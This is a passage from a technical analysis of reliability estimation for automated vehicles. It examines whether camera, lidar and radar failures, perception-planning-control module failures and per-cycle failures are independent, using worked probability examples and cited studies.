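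These experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to justify assuming that they fail independently, and that different inputs can reduce the correlation between errors much more than different architectures can. They do not measure how often camera, lidar and radar channels miss the same pedestrian. The networks were small and made far more errors than would be acceptable in a vehicle, and two views of a digit differ less than a photograph and a radar signal do.

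### The data needed to show low correlation

Gottschalk and colleagues prove that measuring the correlation to show that it is small enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

If two parallel channels fail independently, each can have a failure probability of up to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the highest failure probability allowed for the pair. A correlation of $\rho$ between their failures adds about $\rho\sqrt{t}$ to the probability that both fail. This addition is no larger than $t$ if $\rho$ is at most about $\sqrt{t}$, which is 0.00003 for a target of one in a billion.

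Now suppose the true correlation is zero, the best case for a developer who wants to show that it is low. An estimate from $N$ demands has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the upper confidence limit is about $z/\sqrt{N}$, where $z$ depends on the confidence level. The test succeeds if

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{N}} \le \sqrt{t}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad N \ge \frac{z^2}{t}$$

At 95% confidence, $z^2$ is about 2.7, so the developer needs about $2.7/t$ demands to show that the correlation is low enough. Testing the pair directly takes about $3/t$ failure-free demands. The numbers are similar because both tests depend on how often the two channels fail together, and a tester can only show that joint failures are rare by observing enough demands for one to have happened.

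Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate how many labelled camera frames a developer would need to show that perception is safer than human driving. In their most favourable scenario, direct testing would require 1.5 trillion frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels, the number rises to about 37 billion, not counting the data needed to show that the correlation is that low.

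Testing each scenario separately, as BMW does, only reduces the problem. In Werling and colleagues' example, a vehicle meets a partly blocked lane about once in 50 hours. A limit of one severe injury in a billion hours then allows the system to fail in about one in two million of these encounters. A direct test would take about two million successful trials, far fewer than a billion hours of driving but still too many to stage on a test track.

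### Faults that sensors share

An engineer who lacks enough joint failure data can still look for causes that could affect several channels. Possenti and colleagues divide sensor faults into five categories. *Hardware faults* are physical defects in the sensor, and *environmental faults* come from outside it. *Calibration faults* are errors in alignment or measurement parameters. *Software faults* occur in the sensor's own programs before any AI model processes the data. *Synergistic faults* arise from several interacting causes, as when a lidar with a worn scanning mechanism operates in fog.

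The taxonomy also lists the types of sensor that each fault can affect. Some faults can occur in all three types without ever occurring in all of them at once. A camera can lose data on one day and a radar on another, which does not make their failures dependent. For redundancy, the question is whether one event can affect several channels on the same demand:

| Fault | Sensors it can affect | When one event could affect several channels |
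|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels, a weak laser or a failing radar amplifier | One type each | If the sensors share a cause such as overheating |
| Fog | Camera and lidar | Whenever both have to look through it |
| Rain, snow or airborne dust | All | Whenever they are heavy enough, though radar copes better |
| Dirt or condensation on covers | All | If the same spray or change in temperature reaches several sensors |
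| Misalignment between sensors | All | If they share a mount or a calibration reference |
| Lost or misordered data | All | If the channels share a network, clock or software driver |

Calibration, timing and software faults are easy to overlook because using different physical sensors does not prevent them. If a workshop calibrates the camera, lidar and radar against a target that is half a metre out of place, all three may report obstacles half a metre from their true positions. If a shared clock makes every measurement appear a tenth of a second newer than it is, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second is 1.5 metres closer to a stationary obstacle than each channel calculates. Voting cannot correct either error, because all three channels are wrong by the same amount.

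Possenti and colleagues provide software that adds simulated faults to sensor recordings, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. An engineer could simulate the same cause of failure in all three types of recording and count how often the channels fail together. This would help estimate the probability of a joint failure when the cause is present, but the engineer would still need separate data on how often the cause occurs.

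Public driving datasets supply only part of that information. According to Possenti and colleagues, those that cover adverse conditions focus mainly on weather and underrepresent hardware, calibration, software and combined faults. An engineer who counted joint misses in such data would therefore learn more about the effects of fog and snow than about those of a fault such as a bad clock.

### How much physical diversity helps

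Defenders of redundant sensing reply that different sensors avoid many of these shared causes because cameras use visible light, lidar uses laser pulses and radar uses radio waves. Much of the taxonomy supports this argument. Each hardware fault it lists is specific to one type of sensor, lidar works in the dark, and radar works in both darkness and fog. A camera and a radar should therefore fail together much less often than two similar cameras.

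The physical differences between cameras and radar are a good reason to install both, but not to multiply their failure probabilities. A tester could support, with 95% confidence, the modest claim that radar detects at least 90% of the pedestrians that the camera misses by collecting 29 representative camera misses and finding that the radar detected every one. If each channel misses a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours, a $c$ of at most 1.7 requires the radar to miss no more than about one in 60,000 of the pedestrians that the camera misses. Supporting that claim would take about 180,000 camera misses, or 18 billion hours of driving. The physical differences make the 90% claim plausible, but they give no particular reason to expect a miss rate as low as one in 60,000.

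Developers can also restrict when the vehicle drives itself. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Werling and colleagues assume in their example that the vehicle detects extreme weather and either asks the driver to take over or brings itself to a safe state. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a sensor affected by fog will make the vehicle drive slowly, so that braking for an object that is not there is less dangerous. These measures reduce the risk from shared causes of sensor failure that the vehicle can recognise, but they do not help if a sensor's range has fallen and the vehicle still treats its data as reliable.

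Joint misses are also easy to overlook in road data. If testers use lidar to find pedestrians that the camera missed, they will not find those that both missed. Human labels avoid this dependence on lidar, but Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling takes 5 to 90 minutes per image. They suggest using predictions from stronger networks as substitute labels and checking them on a smaller set labelled by people. Without that check, errors shared by the stronger network and the one under test would look like correct detections. On a test track, testers know where each obstacle is and can count joint misses directly, but only under the conditions they chose.

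## Can positive dependence be argued for perception, planning and control?

The case for positive dependence is that perception, planning and control all work in the same conditions, and a wet road at dusk in heavy traffic is hard for the whole vehicle. The link is less direct than between two sensors, which fog can blind at once because both have to detect the same pedestrian. The three modules do different jobs, so the reason a camera misses a pedestrian usually has little to do with why a planner picks a bad trajectory or a controller brakes too gently. But the modules form a series system, so if their failures are associated (a form of positive dependence), assuming independence never understates the risk.

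### From hard conditions to associated failures

The argument has three premises:

1. The conditions that make driving hard, such as rain, darkness and heavy traffic, are associated.
2. A worse value of any condition never lowers any module's probability of failure.
3. Given the conditions, the modules fail independently.

On a demand with conditions $Z$, module $i$ fails with probability $\theta_i(Z)$. As with the voltage sag on the circuit board, we can give each module its own random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and let it fail when $U_i > 1 - \theta_i(Z)$. Under the third premise, we can take these numbers to be independent of one another and of the conditions, so the numbers and the conditions are jointly associated. By the second premise, every failure indicator is non-decreasing in all of them. The module failures are therefore associated, and the series product is conservative.

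Suppose that conditions are adverse on 10% of demands:

| | Clear (90%) | Adverse (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00590 |
| Planning fails | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.00245 |
| Control fails | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.00059 |
| At least one fails | 0.0016 | 0.0737 | 0.00880 |

Multiplying the overall success probabilities gives a risk of 0.00892, or 892 failures in 100,000 encounters, while the vehicle would actually have 880. Perception and planning fail together about seven times as often as they would under independence, but joint failures are such a small share of all failures that the estimate is only 1.3% too high.

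The union bound gives 894 failures without any of the argument's premises, so the argument justifies lowering the prediction by only two. The argument is still worth testing, because the cases where it doesn't hold also reveal much larger errors that come from how engineers define a module's failure and which inputs they test it on.

### Conditions that oppose each other

If the list contains only one condition, it is automatically associated. If it contains several, an engineer needs evidence that they are associated, which the FKG lattice condition can sometimes provide. Driving conditions are not always associated. For example, darkness and heavy traffic are negatively correlated because traffic thins out after dark.

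Suppose perception fails only at night and planning fails only in busy daytime traffic, each on 1% of all demands. Neither condition makes the other module safer, so both modules respond in the direction the argument requires. But the two conditions never occur together, so the failures never coincide. The true risk that at least one module fails is 0.0200, while assuming independence gives 0.0199.

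A condition can also harm one module and help another. Rain blurs the camera's view, but it may also slow the surrounding traffic and give the planner more time. The planner sometimes creates this effect itself by slowing down when perception is uncertain. In the example above, suppose the planner drives so carefully in adverse conditions that its failure rate there is 0.0002 instead of 0.02, which is below its rate of 0.0005 in clear conditions. Perception and planning then fail together about 1.5 times in a million demands, compared with 2.8 under independence. Multiplying the two modules' overall failure rates therefore overstates the risk that both fail, though only by about 1.3 failures per million demands.

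Slowing down can also make perception's requirement easier to meet. If the specification requires the camera to report a pedestrian early enough for the vehicle to stop, the camera can report later when the vehicle is moving more slowly. The planner then lowers both failure rates by slowing the vehicle in fog, and an engineer cannot tell from the weather alone whether either rate is still higher in fog than on a clear day.

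In series, all these negative covariances cost very little, and the union bound covers them in any case.

### Are the modules independent given the conditions?

Combining all conditions into a single grade, such as clear or adverse, avoids opposing conditions but makes it less plausible that the modules fail independently within each grade. Suppose half of the adverse encounters are in rain and half are at roadworks. Perception fails on 10% of those in rain and never at roadworks, while planning fails on 4% of those at roadworks and never in rain. The averages are still 5% and 2%, as in the table, but the two modules never fail together in adverse conditions. At least one of them fails on 8,350 of a million demands, whereas the product predicts 8,336.

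A longer list of conditions would separate rain from roadworks, but it would also add more pairs that might be negatively dependent and more responses for the engineer to check for every module.

A software diagram cannot show that modules fail independently given the conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) combines learned driving software with a simpler safety layer that can override it. The paper represents the software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if the second can inherit faults from the first. It counts two functions as independent if no path of arrows connects them. Its example is lane detection and obstacle detection, but both use the same sensor data, and low sun could make both fail at once.

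This does not undermine the safety guarantee that Bansal and colleagues prove, which covers cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Their proof never multiplies the two failure probabilities. An engineer who took "independent" in the graph as a reason to multiply them would be making a separate statistical claim.

The graph model has an arrow from perception to planning, so it is hard to defend the assumption that their failures are independent given the conditions. If perception places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, the planner is more likely to choose a bad trajectory, whatever the weather. In the model, a fault passes along each arrow with a fixed probability. Errors passed on this way make failures coincide more often, and the argument for positive dependence can allow for them.

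Let a module's failure probability $\theta_i$ depend on the conditions and also on which upstream modules have failed. Instead of independence given the conditions, assume only that an upstream failure never lowers $\theta_i$. With the same private random numbers as before, a module now fails when

$$U_i > 1 - \theta_i(Z, X_1, \dots, X_{i-1})$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}$ are the failure indicators of the modules before it. Perception's indicator is non-decreasing in $Z$ and $U_1$. The planner's is non-decreasing in $Z$, $U_2$ and perception's indicator, and therefore in $Z$, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The same step applies to the controller. Every failure is then a non-decreasing function of associated variables, so the failures are associated.

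The weaker assumption suits a driving stack much better. It still requires that no upstream error makes a downstream failure less likely, but some errors do.

### Errors that spare the planner

If perception misses an object, the planner won't try to avoid it. That is usually dangerous, but not if the object was harmless and the planner would have reacted badly to it.

Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same object detectors at low and high image resolution and passed the results to several braking controllers and planners. In one frame, missing a bus outside the vehicle's path led to a better decision than detecting it. The detector missed the bus at low resolution. At high resolution it found the bus, but the software wrongly placed it in the path, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

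When switching to high resolution changed the quality of a decision, it made the decision worse in 34–62% of cases across the systems tested. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving, measures of perception quality and decision quality moved in opposite directions on 25–51% of the frames where both changed.

These results weaken the assumption about upstream errors but do not refute it. The assumption concerns probabilities, so it can hold even if errors help in some frames, as long as they do not help on average. Most frames were also unaffected; in one braking test on nuScenes, the choice of resolution changed the loss on only 273 of 3,376. Pham Cong and Luong scored single decisions against a fixed scene, and a worse score for a braking command is not the same as a planning failure. However, using high resolution for every frame of all 850 nuScenes scenes did not reliably reduce the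 braking loss, so an engineer can't assume that better perception helps the next module even on average.

The sign of the dependence between perception and planning failures probably varies with the kind of perception error. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure phantom objects by how much speed the vehicle loses, and missed objects by how hard it would have to brake. A vehicle that has slowed for a phantom has more time to deal with a real pedestrian a moment later, while one that has overlooked something has less time. If "perception failure" covers both errors, its effect on the planner combines the two, and the sign can differ between a city street with many phantoms and a motorway with few.

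### Two definitions of a planning failure

Whether perception and planning failures coincide also depends on how an engineer defines a planning failure. Suppose that the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and that the vehicle never stops for a pedestrian it has missed. When the camera does report the pedestrian, the planner chooses a trajectory that hits them 0.2% of the time. Leaving control aside, the vehicle fails on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.01198 of demands. There are two natural ways to count the planner's failures:

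| The planner fails if its trajectory hits | Planner's failure probability | Independence product | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian that the camera reported | 0.00198 | 0.01196 | 0.01198 |
| a real pedestrian, reported or not | 0.01198 | 0.02186 | 0.01198 |

The vehicle and its accidents are the same in both rows. Under the first definition, the planner cannot fail on a pedestrian that the camera missed, so the failures never coincide and the product is slightly too low. Under the second, the planner fails every time the camera does, and the product is almost twice the true risk because it counts each missed pedestrian twice.

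Anyone trying to debug a planner would prefer the first definition, since it doesn't count the camera's mistakes as planner failures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use it in *MoDitector* to search automatically for crashes caused by a chosen module. They tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They consider the planner at fault if its trajectory collides with objects at the positions given by perception and prediction. To judge prediction, which forecasts how other road users will move, they first shift each object's true path by perception's error in locating it, so that they count only the error prediction adds.

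*MoDitector* attributes a crash to one module only if no other module made an error in the half second before it. The categories are therefore mutually exclusive by definition. The same is true of the categories in a company's accident log if each accident can be assigned only one root cause.

Such a log hides any positive dependence. In the earlier example with clear and adverse conditions, at least one module fails on 8,805 of a million demands. If investigators blame the first module in the chain that failed, the log shows 5,900 perception failures, 2,350 planning failures and 555 control failures. About 100 demands on which perception and planning both failed appear only as perception failures. The three counts add up to the right total, but multiplying the corresponding success probabilities gives 8,786 failures, slightly too few. An engineer with this kind of log should add the rates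 and not use the log to estimate a correlation.

Even a crash attributed to one module may have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues reran the crashes they had attributed to perception alone, replacing its output with the true positions of all objects. This prevented 89% of the crashes, and the figure for prediction was also 89%. In the remaining crashes, the downstream modules made unsafe decisions even with correct data.

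### Joint errors in a driving stack

Measurements of how often perception, planning and control fail on the same demand are scarce. The closest evidence is a preliminary study for *MoDitector*, in which Wang and colleagues ran two existing tools that search for dangerous scenarios. One tool found 98 collisions, 51 of which followed an error in a single module. The other found 265, 75 of which followed an error in a single module. For both tools, most of the remaining collisions followed errors in several modules.

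If module errors were rare and independent, nearly all collisions would involve just one. The high share with several errors therefore suggests positive dependence, but there are two other explanations. The tools deliberately looked for difficult situations, so their scenarios do not represent ordinary driving. Errors were also common because *MoDitector* uses strict limits, and common errors often coincide by chance. For example, a predicted position more than about 10 centimetres off can count as an error. The study also counted only collisions, but estimating a covariance would require the number of runs in which modules made errors without a collision.

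Most small errors are in fact harmless. In 100 runs without a collision, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the output of one module at a time and recorded how many runs then failed:

| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (boxes around objects off by up to 10%, 20%, 50%) | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Prediction (positions off by up to 0.1 m, 0.5 m, 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
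| Planning (positions off by up to 0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

With limits this strict, the modules do not form a series system, because the vehicle usually survives an error in one of them. Treating every such error as a system failure would overstate the risk far more than any correlation could. Kaul and colleagues likewise found that 65–93% of perception errors in two driving datasets fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The series formula gives a very pessimistic result unless violating a module's specification causes the system to fail.

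### A chain of language models

A more direct measurement comes from outside driving, in a two-stage intrusion-detection pipeline studied by Li. The first stage assigns network traffic to one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack. The second classifies the attack as one of four variants. Each stage outputs a set of plausible labels and fails if that set omits the right label.

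Li tested six open-weight language models on one attack category from each of two datasets. The mean correlation between the failures of the two stages was 0.30, but it differed greatly between the two categories. For denial-of-service attacks the mean was 0.01, and two of the six models had a slightly negative correlation. For probing attacks, in which someone scans a network for weaknesses, the mean was 0.58, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.78.

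An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher values, close to 1, because a fixed table translated each traffic category into an attack technique. The second stage was in effect repeating the first stage's classification task. If one label follows from the other, getting the broad label wrong means getting the narrow one wrong too, even if the models have learned nothing that links the stages. The same could happen in a vehicle if perception were specified as "detects the pedestrian" and the planner as "responds to the pedestrian".

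To find out where the remaining correlation came from, Li paired the stages in three ways:

| | Same model for both stages | Different models | Same model, inputs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| Probing attacks | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |

Using different models barely changed the correlation, but shuffling the inputs between the stages removed it. For probing attacks, the dependence therefore came from inputs that were hard at both stages, not from anything specific to one model.

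This comparison also tests whether the stages fail independently given the difficulty of the input. If different models fail independently at a fixed difficulty, the same-model covariance minus the different-model covariance equals the dependence that difficulty does not explain. For probing attacks, the estimated difference was 0.0002 (95% interval −0.0057 to 0.0053), compared with a total covariance of 0.018. Shared difficulty could therefore explain all of the dependence, but the interval is also consistent with another source contributing up to about 30% of it.

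The result supports the idea that different tasks can be hard on the same occasions, but it does not come from a driving system. Both stages read the same network data, whereas a planner works mainly from perception's output. Li also scored the second stage with the model trained for the correct attack category, so errors in the first stage never reached it. The measured correlation therefore excludes error propagation, the mechanism that makes positive dependence most plausible in a vehicle. The near-zero result for denial-of-service attacks is another reason for caution, because an engineer could not have told from the pipeline's design which task had the correlation.

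A developer could repeat the comparison with driving recordings by pairing one system's perception failures with another system's planning failures on the same stretch of road. If the failures were still correlated, the correlation would have to come from the road and the conditions.

### A model that assumes dependence

Without such measurements, modellers choose the dependence themselves. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* models a vehicle moving between eight states, defined by whether it is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection or on open road, and whether a hazard requires braking. The rates of movement between these states come from recordings of human drivers. The failure rates of perception and of the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) are mostly assumed, and the modellers vary these assumptions to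 see which ones matter.

In the experiments that combine both kinds of failure, the policy fails between 1 and 1,000 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one. The modellers do not derive this ratio from data, but they give a reason to expect some dependence, namely that especially hazardous surroundings may also be especially hard to perceive.

The ratio hardly affected the probability of an accident, which depended almost entirely on how often the policy fails when perception has worked. In the most extreme case, perception overlooks a hazard once in 100,000 times, and when it does, the policy's failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001, or about 1% of the policy's ordinary failure rate.

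This conclusion also depends on the experiments' assumption that perception always notices the hazard after a short delay and that the delay never causes an accident by itself. A perception failure therefore does harm only if the policy also fails, which makes the two a parallel pair for late detections. If some late detections led directly to a crash, perception failures would add to the risk without a policy failure, and the ratio would matter even less by comparison.

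### Tests on the wrong inputs

So far, we have assumed that each module's failure probability is correct and questioned only the dependence between modules. A bigger problem arises when engineers test a planner on perfect data and then connect it to a real perception module.

Suppose perception meets its specification if it places a pedestrian within half a metre of their true position, and it fails to do so on 1% of demands. In tests with exact positions, the planner fails on 0.2% of demands. With real perception outputs that are off by no more than half a metre, it fails on 0.6%. The risk calculated from the planner's test result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.01198, but the true risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.994 = 0.01594, a third higher.

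Positive dependence cannot make up the difference. The extra planning failures all occur on demands where perception has met its specification, so they can't coincide with perception failures. The union bound doesn't correct the error either, because it adds the same incorrect number and gives 0.012. This can happen without either module performing worse than its own test record, since perception stays within its tolerance and the planner would still pass its original test.

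Researchers often test modules with idealized inputs. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), motion prediction benchmarks typically supply cleaned-up perception results, and models trained on them often do much worse with real ones. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a braking controller that received the true state of a simulated road missed none of the situations that required braking. This was to be expected, because the experiment defined those situations from the same true state. The same controller missed some when it used camera-based perception. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compared planners in CARLA and found that access to true data helped most clearly on long drives, where errors can build up.

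A planner's own actions also change its inputs. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) further trained a published planner in the conventional way, by rewarding the whole trajectory it proposes from a recorded situation. Its score on such recordings rose from 0.698 to 0.809. On the road, however, a vehicle follows only the first part of each trajectory before it plans again from its new position and speed. In simulations of this replanning, the training lowered the success rate from 82.2% to 78.1% and raised the collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%. An engineer who relied on the recordings would have concluded that the planner had become safer.

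Perception has the same problem when it is moved to a different vehicle. Zhu and colleagues installed a published detector on a car with five cameras and gave it the correct calibration. Its accuracy at finding vehicles was only 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting assumptions left over from its original cameras raised this to 0.420 without retraining. Li saw a more extreme failure when a traffic classifier calibrated on one of two datasets received data from the other. In all 12 such tests, the classifier's output never included the right label, even though its single best guess was right up to 78% of the time.

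There is a way to multiply that avoids both the mismatch and the question of dependence. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\text{all work}) = P(\text{perception works}) \times P(\text{planning works} \mid \text{perception works}) \times P(\text{control works} \mid \text{both work})$$

This rule is exact, however the failures depend on each other. In the example with the half-metre tolerance, it correctly gives 0.99 × 0.994 for the first two modules. Li uses it to show that upper limits on these conditional failure rates give a valid limit for the whole chain, but warns that separate guarantees for each stage do not usually provide those conditional limits.

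To measure the planner's conditional failure rate, a tester has to run the planner on the perception module's actual outputs, using demands on which that module met its specification. This makes modular testing less convenient, because each new perception module makes different small errors and so requires a new test of the planner. Alternatively, the tester can measure the share of demands on which *some* error within the tolerance would make the planner fail. Adding that share to perception's failure probability gives an upper bound on the risk from the two modules, and the bound stays valid for any later perception module that meets the same specification equally often. The bound may be much higher than the true risk, since real perception errors are rarely the worst ones that the specification allows.

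## Failures over successive time steps

An automated vehicle senses, plans and steers many times a second, so one encounter with a pedestrian lasts dozens of control cycles. Engineers often start from a failure rate per cycle, such as the share of camera frames in which a detector misses the pedestrian, and combine it across cycles to get a failure probability for the whole encounter. Even for a single module, the result depends on whether failures in different cycles are independent, just as a system's failure probability depends on whether its modules fail independently.

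If a single failed cycle is enough to cause an accident, the cycles are in series. For example, an airbag controller does harm if it fires by mistake in even one cycle. If harm requires several failed cycles in a row, those cycles are in parallel, because one success among them prevents the harm. Perception software usually includes a tracker, which bridges short gaps in detection by remembering objects the detector has found.

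### Rules that tolerate short gaps

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the fourteen misses last 1.4 seconds. The detector makes a hazardous miss in about 23% of frames, including a margin for sampling error. If misses were independent, the probability that fourteen given frames were all misses would be about 1.3 in a billion.

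Salvi and colleagues instead count every hazardous miss as a crash, which treats the frames as a series system. Their figure of 23% is also the upper limit for the parallel system, and it is about 180 million times the estimate that assumes independence. Only data on how long misses last can narrow this gap.

Other rules allow a few successes within a run of errors. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts an error as persistent if it occupies roughly the same part of the image in at least 10 of 15 successive frames. Fifteen frames at 30 per second last half a second, the estimated critical time for reacting to a persistent false object. The rule treats the frames as modules in a k-out-of-n system.

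How long a detection gap the vehicle can tolerate depends on the software that follows perception. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. The gap did harm even after detection recovered, because the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as newly detected and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The harm from a phantom object, which Kaul and colleagues measure in lost speed, grows the longer the phantom persists.

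### Association in time

Esary and colleagues extend association to a module observed repeatedly. Its failures are *associated in time* if, for every finite set of times, the failure indicators at those times are associated. Multiplying the per-cycle survival probabilities (the series product) then never understates the risk of at least one failure, and multiplying the per-cycle failure probabilities (the parallel product) never overstates the risk of failure in every cycle.

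A module that never recovers always has this property. It works for some number of cycles and then stays failed, so if we list its possible histories from the latest failure to the earliest, no cycle's failure indicator decreases from one history to the next.

For a module that alternates between working and failed, let $a$ be the probability that a working module still works in the next cycle, and $b$ the probability that a failed module is still failed. Suppose that the next state depends on the past only through the current state. The failures are associated in time if

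$$a + b \ge 1$$

The condition can be written as $b \ge 1 - a$, which means that a failure is at least as likely after a failed cycle as after a working one.

The proof generates each state from the previous state and a fresh random draw with three possible outcomes:

- with probability $1-b$, the module works, whatever its previous state;
- with probability $a+b-1$, it repeats its previous state;
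- with probability $1-a$, it fails, whatever its previous state.

These outcomes give the right probabilities. A working module keeps working with probability $(1-b) + (a+b-1) = a$, and a failed one stays failed with probability $(a+b-1) + (1-a) = b$. The condition ensures that the probability of the second outcome is not negative.

If we number the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the new failure indicator is a non-decreasing function of the previous indicator and the draw. The first indicator is associated because any single random variable is, and each draw is independent of everything before it. The sequence therefore stays associated as each cycle is added, by the closure properties of association. The argument holds for any starting state, and $a$ and $b$ can change from cycle to cycle as long as their sum never falls below 1.

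In continuous time, the condition $a+b \ge 1$ always holds if the times to failure and to recovery are exponentially distributed. With failure rate $\lambda$ and recovery rate $\mu$, the two probabilities for observations a time $t$ apart add up to $1 + e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}$. In discrete time, Esary and colleagues call the condition "a necessary hypothesis". If $a+b$ is below 1, neighbouring cycles have negative covariance, which rules out association.

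If several modules run independently and each is associated in time, so are all coherent systems built from them, including systems that share modules. Esary and colleagues use this result to apply the minimal cut bound to a complete mission rather than a single moment.

### One chain in series and in parallel

Suppose a module fails in 0.1% of cycles and a failed cycle is followed by another 90% of the time. For the overall rate to stay at 0.1%, a working cycle must be followed by a failed one with probability 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.999, or about 0.0001. Then $a+b$ is about 1.9, and the correlation between neighbouring cycles, $a+b-1$, is about 0.9.

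For 1,000 cycles in series, the probability that none fails is

$$0.999 \times (1 - 0.0001001)^{999} \approx 0.904$$

so at least one fails with probability 0.096. For three given consecutive cycles in parallel, the probability that all fail is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081. The same chain gives these results:

| Event | Assuming independence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,000 cycles fails | 0.63 | 0.096 |
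| Three given consecutive cycles all fail | one in a billion | 0.00081 |
| At least 10 of 15 given consecutive cycles fail | $3 \times 10^{-27}$ | 0.0006 |
| Three consecutive failures occur somewhere in 1,000 cycles | one in a million | 0.078 |

The module's failures come in episodes that last ten cycles on average, so it has a tenth as many episodes as failed cycles. The series product treats the cycles as independent, and it gives a risk 6.6 times too high because there are 1,000 cycles and each episode covers about ten of them. In a series of a few modules that rarely fail, a moderate correlation changes the risk by only a few percent.

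An engineer can avoid most of this excess by counting the starts of episodes instead of failed cycles. If any cycle fails, either the first cycle fails or an episode starts in one of the other 999. The union bound over these events is 0.001 + 999 × 0.0001 = 0.1009, which is 5% above the true risk. This bound does not require association.

The last row of the table combines both structures. Each of the 998 groups of three consecutive cycles is a minimal cut, so the system fails if all three cycles in any group fail. The minimal cut bound is 0.55, about seven times the true value, because a single long episode can fill many overlapping groups. Counting only the starts of episodes that last at least three cycles gives 0.082.

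Two modules with the same $b$ can have long runs of failures at different rates if the chance of failure depends on more than the previous cycle. Suppose that 90% of episodes last one cycle and the other 10% last 91. The average length is still ten cycles, and a failed cycle is still followed by another 90% of the time. But the probability that fourteen given consecutive cycles all fail is 0.00078, about three times the 0.00025 that the two-state chain predicts. Test records should therefore include the length of every episode.

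### Faults that alternate or recur

Some detection failures last for a single frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which a detector finds an object in one frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the one after. If all of a detector's misses lasted one frame, $b$ would be zero, the condition would not hold, and three consecutive failures would be impossible. With 0.1% of cycles failed, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 cycles would then be 0.6327, slightly above the 0.6323 given by the series product.

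A similar pattern arises when a module restarts after every error and the restart clears the fault. In the extreme case, two processors take turns and one is always wrong. At least one of any two consecutive cycles is then certain to fail, but assuming independence would put the probability of this at 0.75.

Periodic faults cause a larger error over long stretches. If a background task delays perception in exactly one cycle out of every thousand, a stretch of 1,000 cycles is certain to contain a failure, but the series product gives a probability of 0.63. No kind of dependence can make the product fall further below the true risk, because the true risk is at most the union bound or 1, whichever is smaller, and the product is always at least 63% of that value. The sign of the dependence also varies with the interval between cycles, since neighbouring cycles never fail together but a failure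 in one cycle guarantees another exactly 1,000 cycles later. A backup check that runs once every 1,000 cycles could therefore coincide with the fault every time.

### Earlier errors change later inputs

The chain has fixed probabilities, but a vehicle's errors affect what its sensors record next. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe this closed loop. Perception estimates the vehicle's state, the controller acts on the estimate, and the vehicle moves to a new state, from which the next sensor reading comes. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write such a loop as equations for an automatic braking system. In condensed form,

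$$z_t = h(g(x_t, v_t)), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, c(z_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $v_t$ is sensor noise, $g$ and $h$ are sensing and perception, $z_t$ records whether perception reports an obstacle, $c$ is the controller and $f$ describes the vehicle's motion. Even if the noise is independent from cycle to cycle, the errors generally aren't, because missing an obstacle changes how the vehicle brakes and therefore how far away it is when it takes the next image.

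A missed detection can make the next miss less likely, because a vehicle that keeps going soon reaches a distance at which the obstacle is easier to detect, though it has less room to stop. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, measured how often a lidar detector missed vehicles in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving. It missed 43.4% of those 30 to 40 metres away but only 6.9% of those 10 to 20 metres away. Getting closer does not always help. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 10 miles per hour in which confidence in a stop sign partly hidden by a person started high and then reversed.

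Per-cycle rates must therefore come from closed-loop operation, with the vehicle acting on its own perception. A miss rate measured from recordings depends on the distances and speeds that the original driver chose. The detector in Zhu and Feng's study would show a miss rate six times as high if that driver usually followed other vehicles at 35 metres instead of 15.

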